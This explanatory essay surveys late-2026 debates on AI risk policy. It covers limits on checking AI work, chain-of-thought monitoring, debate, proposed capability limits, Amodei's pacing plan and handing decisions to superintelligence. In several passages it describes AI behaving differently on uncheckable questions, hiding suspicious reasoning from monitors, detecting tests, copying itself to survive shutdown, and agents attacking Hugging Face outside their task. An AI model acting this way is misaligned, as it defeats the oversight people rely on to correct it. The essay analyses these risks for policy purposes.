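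New capabilities can also appear with little warning. By early December 2026, after recent advances in cryptography, the American government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026) is waiting for clearer details, but warns in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance.

A machine might not have to seize power, because people could give it power. If an agent manages payments or a power grid better than the staff do, its owner has a reason to give it more access. People can still refuse each of these permissions, so the critics' point is a useful guide to policy. It is less reassuring if a machine can copy itself to other computers, because switching off the original would not stop the copies.

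### Checking work that people can't follow

People can correct an AI system only if they notice its mistakes. Mathematicians could trust a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before they understood it if a program had checked every step. No program can check a pension reform, a medical plan or a research agenda this way, because there are no agreed rules from which the right answer follows.

Waiting for the results helps only partly. If a new drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one such death. A pension reform may take forty years to show its full effects, and nobody will see what would have happened without it. A research agenda can fail even if it was the best choice at the time.

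Testing the machine on easier questions has a similar weakness. If people check 1,000 of its answers and find them all correct, they can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 0.3% of such questions. But that figure applies only to questions people can check, and a machine that can recognise those questions could answer the others differently.

One remedy already in use is to monitor a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. This works only if the text reflects the model's computation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warns in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that monitoring may become less effective because advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them. Developers could weaken monitoring further by penalising suspicious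 passages during training, since a model might learn to omit the passages but keep the behaviour.

In 2018 Amodei and two colleagues proposed another method, called debate. Two models argue in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose one model presents an argument of 1,000 steps and the other rejects its conclusion. The critic has to say whether the first mistake comes before or after step 500, then keeps halving the part it has picked. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge assesses only that step. The method suits arguments that break down into steps a person can judge. A prediction of how voters will react to a pension reform might combine faint patterns from millions of cases, with no single step for the judge to inspect.

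Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal calculations without relying on what the model writes. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei includes it in the work that slower development would allow. He presumably doesn't think it is ready to replace other checks.

AI could do some of this research itself. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects it to help, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining. One reason may be that a computer can measure a fall in log-perplexity immediately, whereas there is no reliable way to check whether a new monitor catches deception.

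### Benefits, wages and power

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". He has personal reasons for urgency, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects that what people can do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity, and that most people could live more meaningful lives than they can now. (Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.)

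Amodei's medical forecast is the easiest of these to check, and the early end of its range, 2031, looks very optimistic. A trial that follows patients for five years would take up all the time until then, so most cures by 2031 would have to come from treatments already in trials, unless regulators accepted evidence that takes less time to gather.

Machines that are better than people at everything wouldn't necessarily end paid work. As long as computers are scarce, it makes sense to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave other jobs to people, but those jobs may pay badly. If a machine does in one hour what takes an accountant ten, and an hour of machine time costs $20, clients have no reason to pay the accountant more than $2 an hour. Most of the gains would then go to whoever owns the machines.

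Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's economic proposals, which include wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger social safety net. Wage insurance typically covers part of the difference when someone's new job pays less than their old one, so it helps only people who find a new job. Capital accounts hold investments, which would keep producing income even if human work lost most of its value. The accounts would have to be large, though, because $10,000 earning 5% produces only $500 a year.

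Political power could become concentrated in the same way. According to TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, Altman writes that either a handful of companies will hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it in a decentralised way. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. A government or company whose machines did this work would have much less to fear from such resistance. Perfectly obedient AI could therefore leave most people with no control over their future.

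OpenAI writes in *Built for broad benefit* that it wants power to be widely distributed, although it is one of the small group of companies that Altman describes. Wider access to the best models would weaken that group but would also let more people use the models for attacks. Amodei is more worried that authoritarian states will build such AI first, which is one of his reasons for opposing a complete halt.

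### Common limits on capability

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting text) and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The industry would then set the next limit.

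A limit on prediction has an advantage over a limit on computing power, which would not restrict gains from using that power more efficiently. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking personally, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

However, Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a date for it. The measure is also easy to distort. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its error per token and makes its models look closer to any limit. A company could make its model look further from the limit by switching to a tokeniser that produces fewer tokens. With 10% fewer tokens, a model that had scored 0.70 would score about 0.78 while being equally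 good. Measuring error per character would prevent this, but companies could still make their models more capable through later training.

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they proposed limiting how far superintelligence exceeds people. They want limits because even a system perfectly aligned with human aims could escape human control, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models.

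Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They chose perplexity as their measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it provides no human score from which to measure the gap between AI and people.

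They also leave it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI had already called for people around the world to set the bounds for AI democratically, and admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei wants companies to keep improving their models, but more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and attack, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

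His September essay sets out three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, as some bank supervisors have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

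*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and safety standards that get stricter as AI becomes more capable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that the authorities could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

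The speed limit, the most specific of these proposals, would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). If each new model helps to build the next, the limit allows at most six such steps a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, however quickly AI does research. This would rule out the runaway case in the growth model.

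But the wait limits only the number of steps, and each step could still be large. The older model could keep working on the successor during the wait. A law would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would allow 26 steps a year.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, the delay would use up roughly 12 to 23% of such a lead. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports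 that he therefore wants to combine the delay with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and supports three bills in Congress that would tighten them.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the principles but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, since a company that wanted to game them probably could. He adds that evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. These objections apply even more strongly to voluntary agreements such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September. The accord isn't legally enforceable.

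Governments may also refuse to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's call as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Even a willing legislature might be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

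Others want a ban, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would recognise that point. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition comes from fear of China and how much from the benefits he expects.

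### Whether to hand over decisions

If researchers solved all these problems and built a superintelligence that people had good reason to trust, people would have to choose whether to let it make the important decisions.

The case for removing human reviewers is that they could make the results worse. If an AI judge gets 1% of cases wrong, and a human reviewer corrects half of those mistakes but also overturns 2% of the correct rulings, the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%. More people then receive wrong rulings for the sake of the principle that a human should have the last word. A company or country that kept its reviewers might also fall behind rivals that removed them.

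Altman and Brockman strongly oppose even a gradual handover. Altman objects to the loss of human agency and, according to Business Today, says he doesn't want to be a Labrador, an animal that lives comfortably while others make its decisions. His objection would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. A more cautious reason to refuse is that people could be wrong about the machine's trustworthiness and have no way to take back control.

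Mowshowitz opposes a handover too, but he thinks strong forces would push people towards one and all the known alternatives look even worse once a superintelligence exists. He writes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He concludes that if nobody can find a good plan even for a trustworthy superintelligence, it would be kind of insane to keep trying to build one.

People can delegate a decision without giving up the right to take it back. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, for example, but can change the law if they dislike the results. This arrangement might also work for a superintelligence if people kept the knowledge to judge its decisions and the skills to manage without it. A legal right to take over again might be of little use if no human had run a power grid or negotiated a treaty for thirty years.

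### Whether the scenario distracts from present harms

Some critics think this discussion draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and reproducing social biases, and to hold those companies responsible. Others suspect the companies' motives. Alberto notes that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

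Such a motive wouldn't make the warning false. The point about priorities is more serious, because legislators have limited time. A cap on log-perplexity wouldn't help a tenant rejected by a faulty screening program. Other measures would help with both kinds of harm. Amodei, for instance, wants AI companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through negligence, and that rule could apply to a screening program as well as to a swarm of agents. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute, because it harmed a real company and came from agents acting far outside their task.
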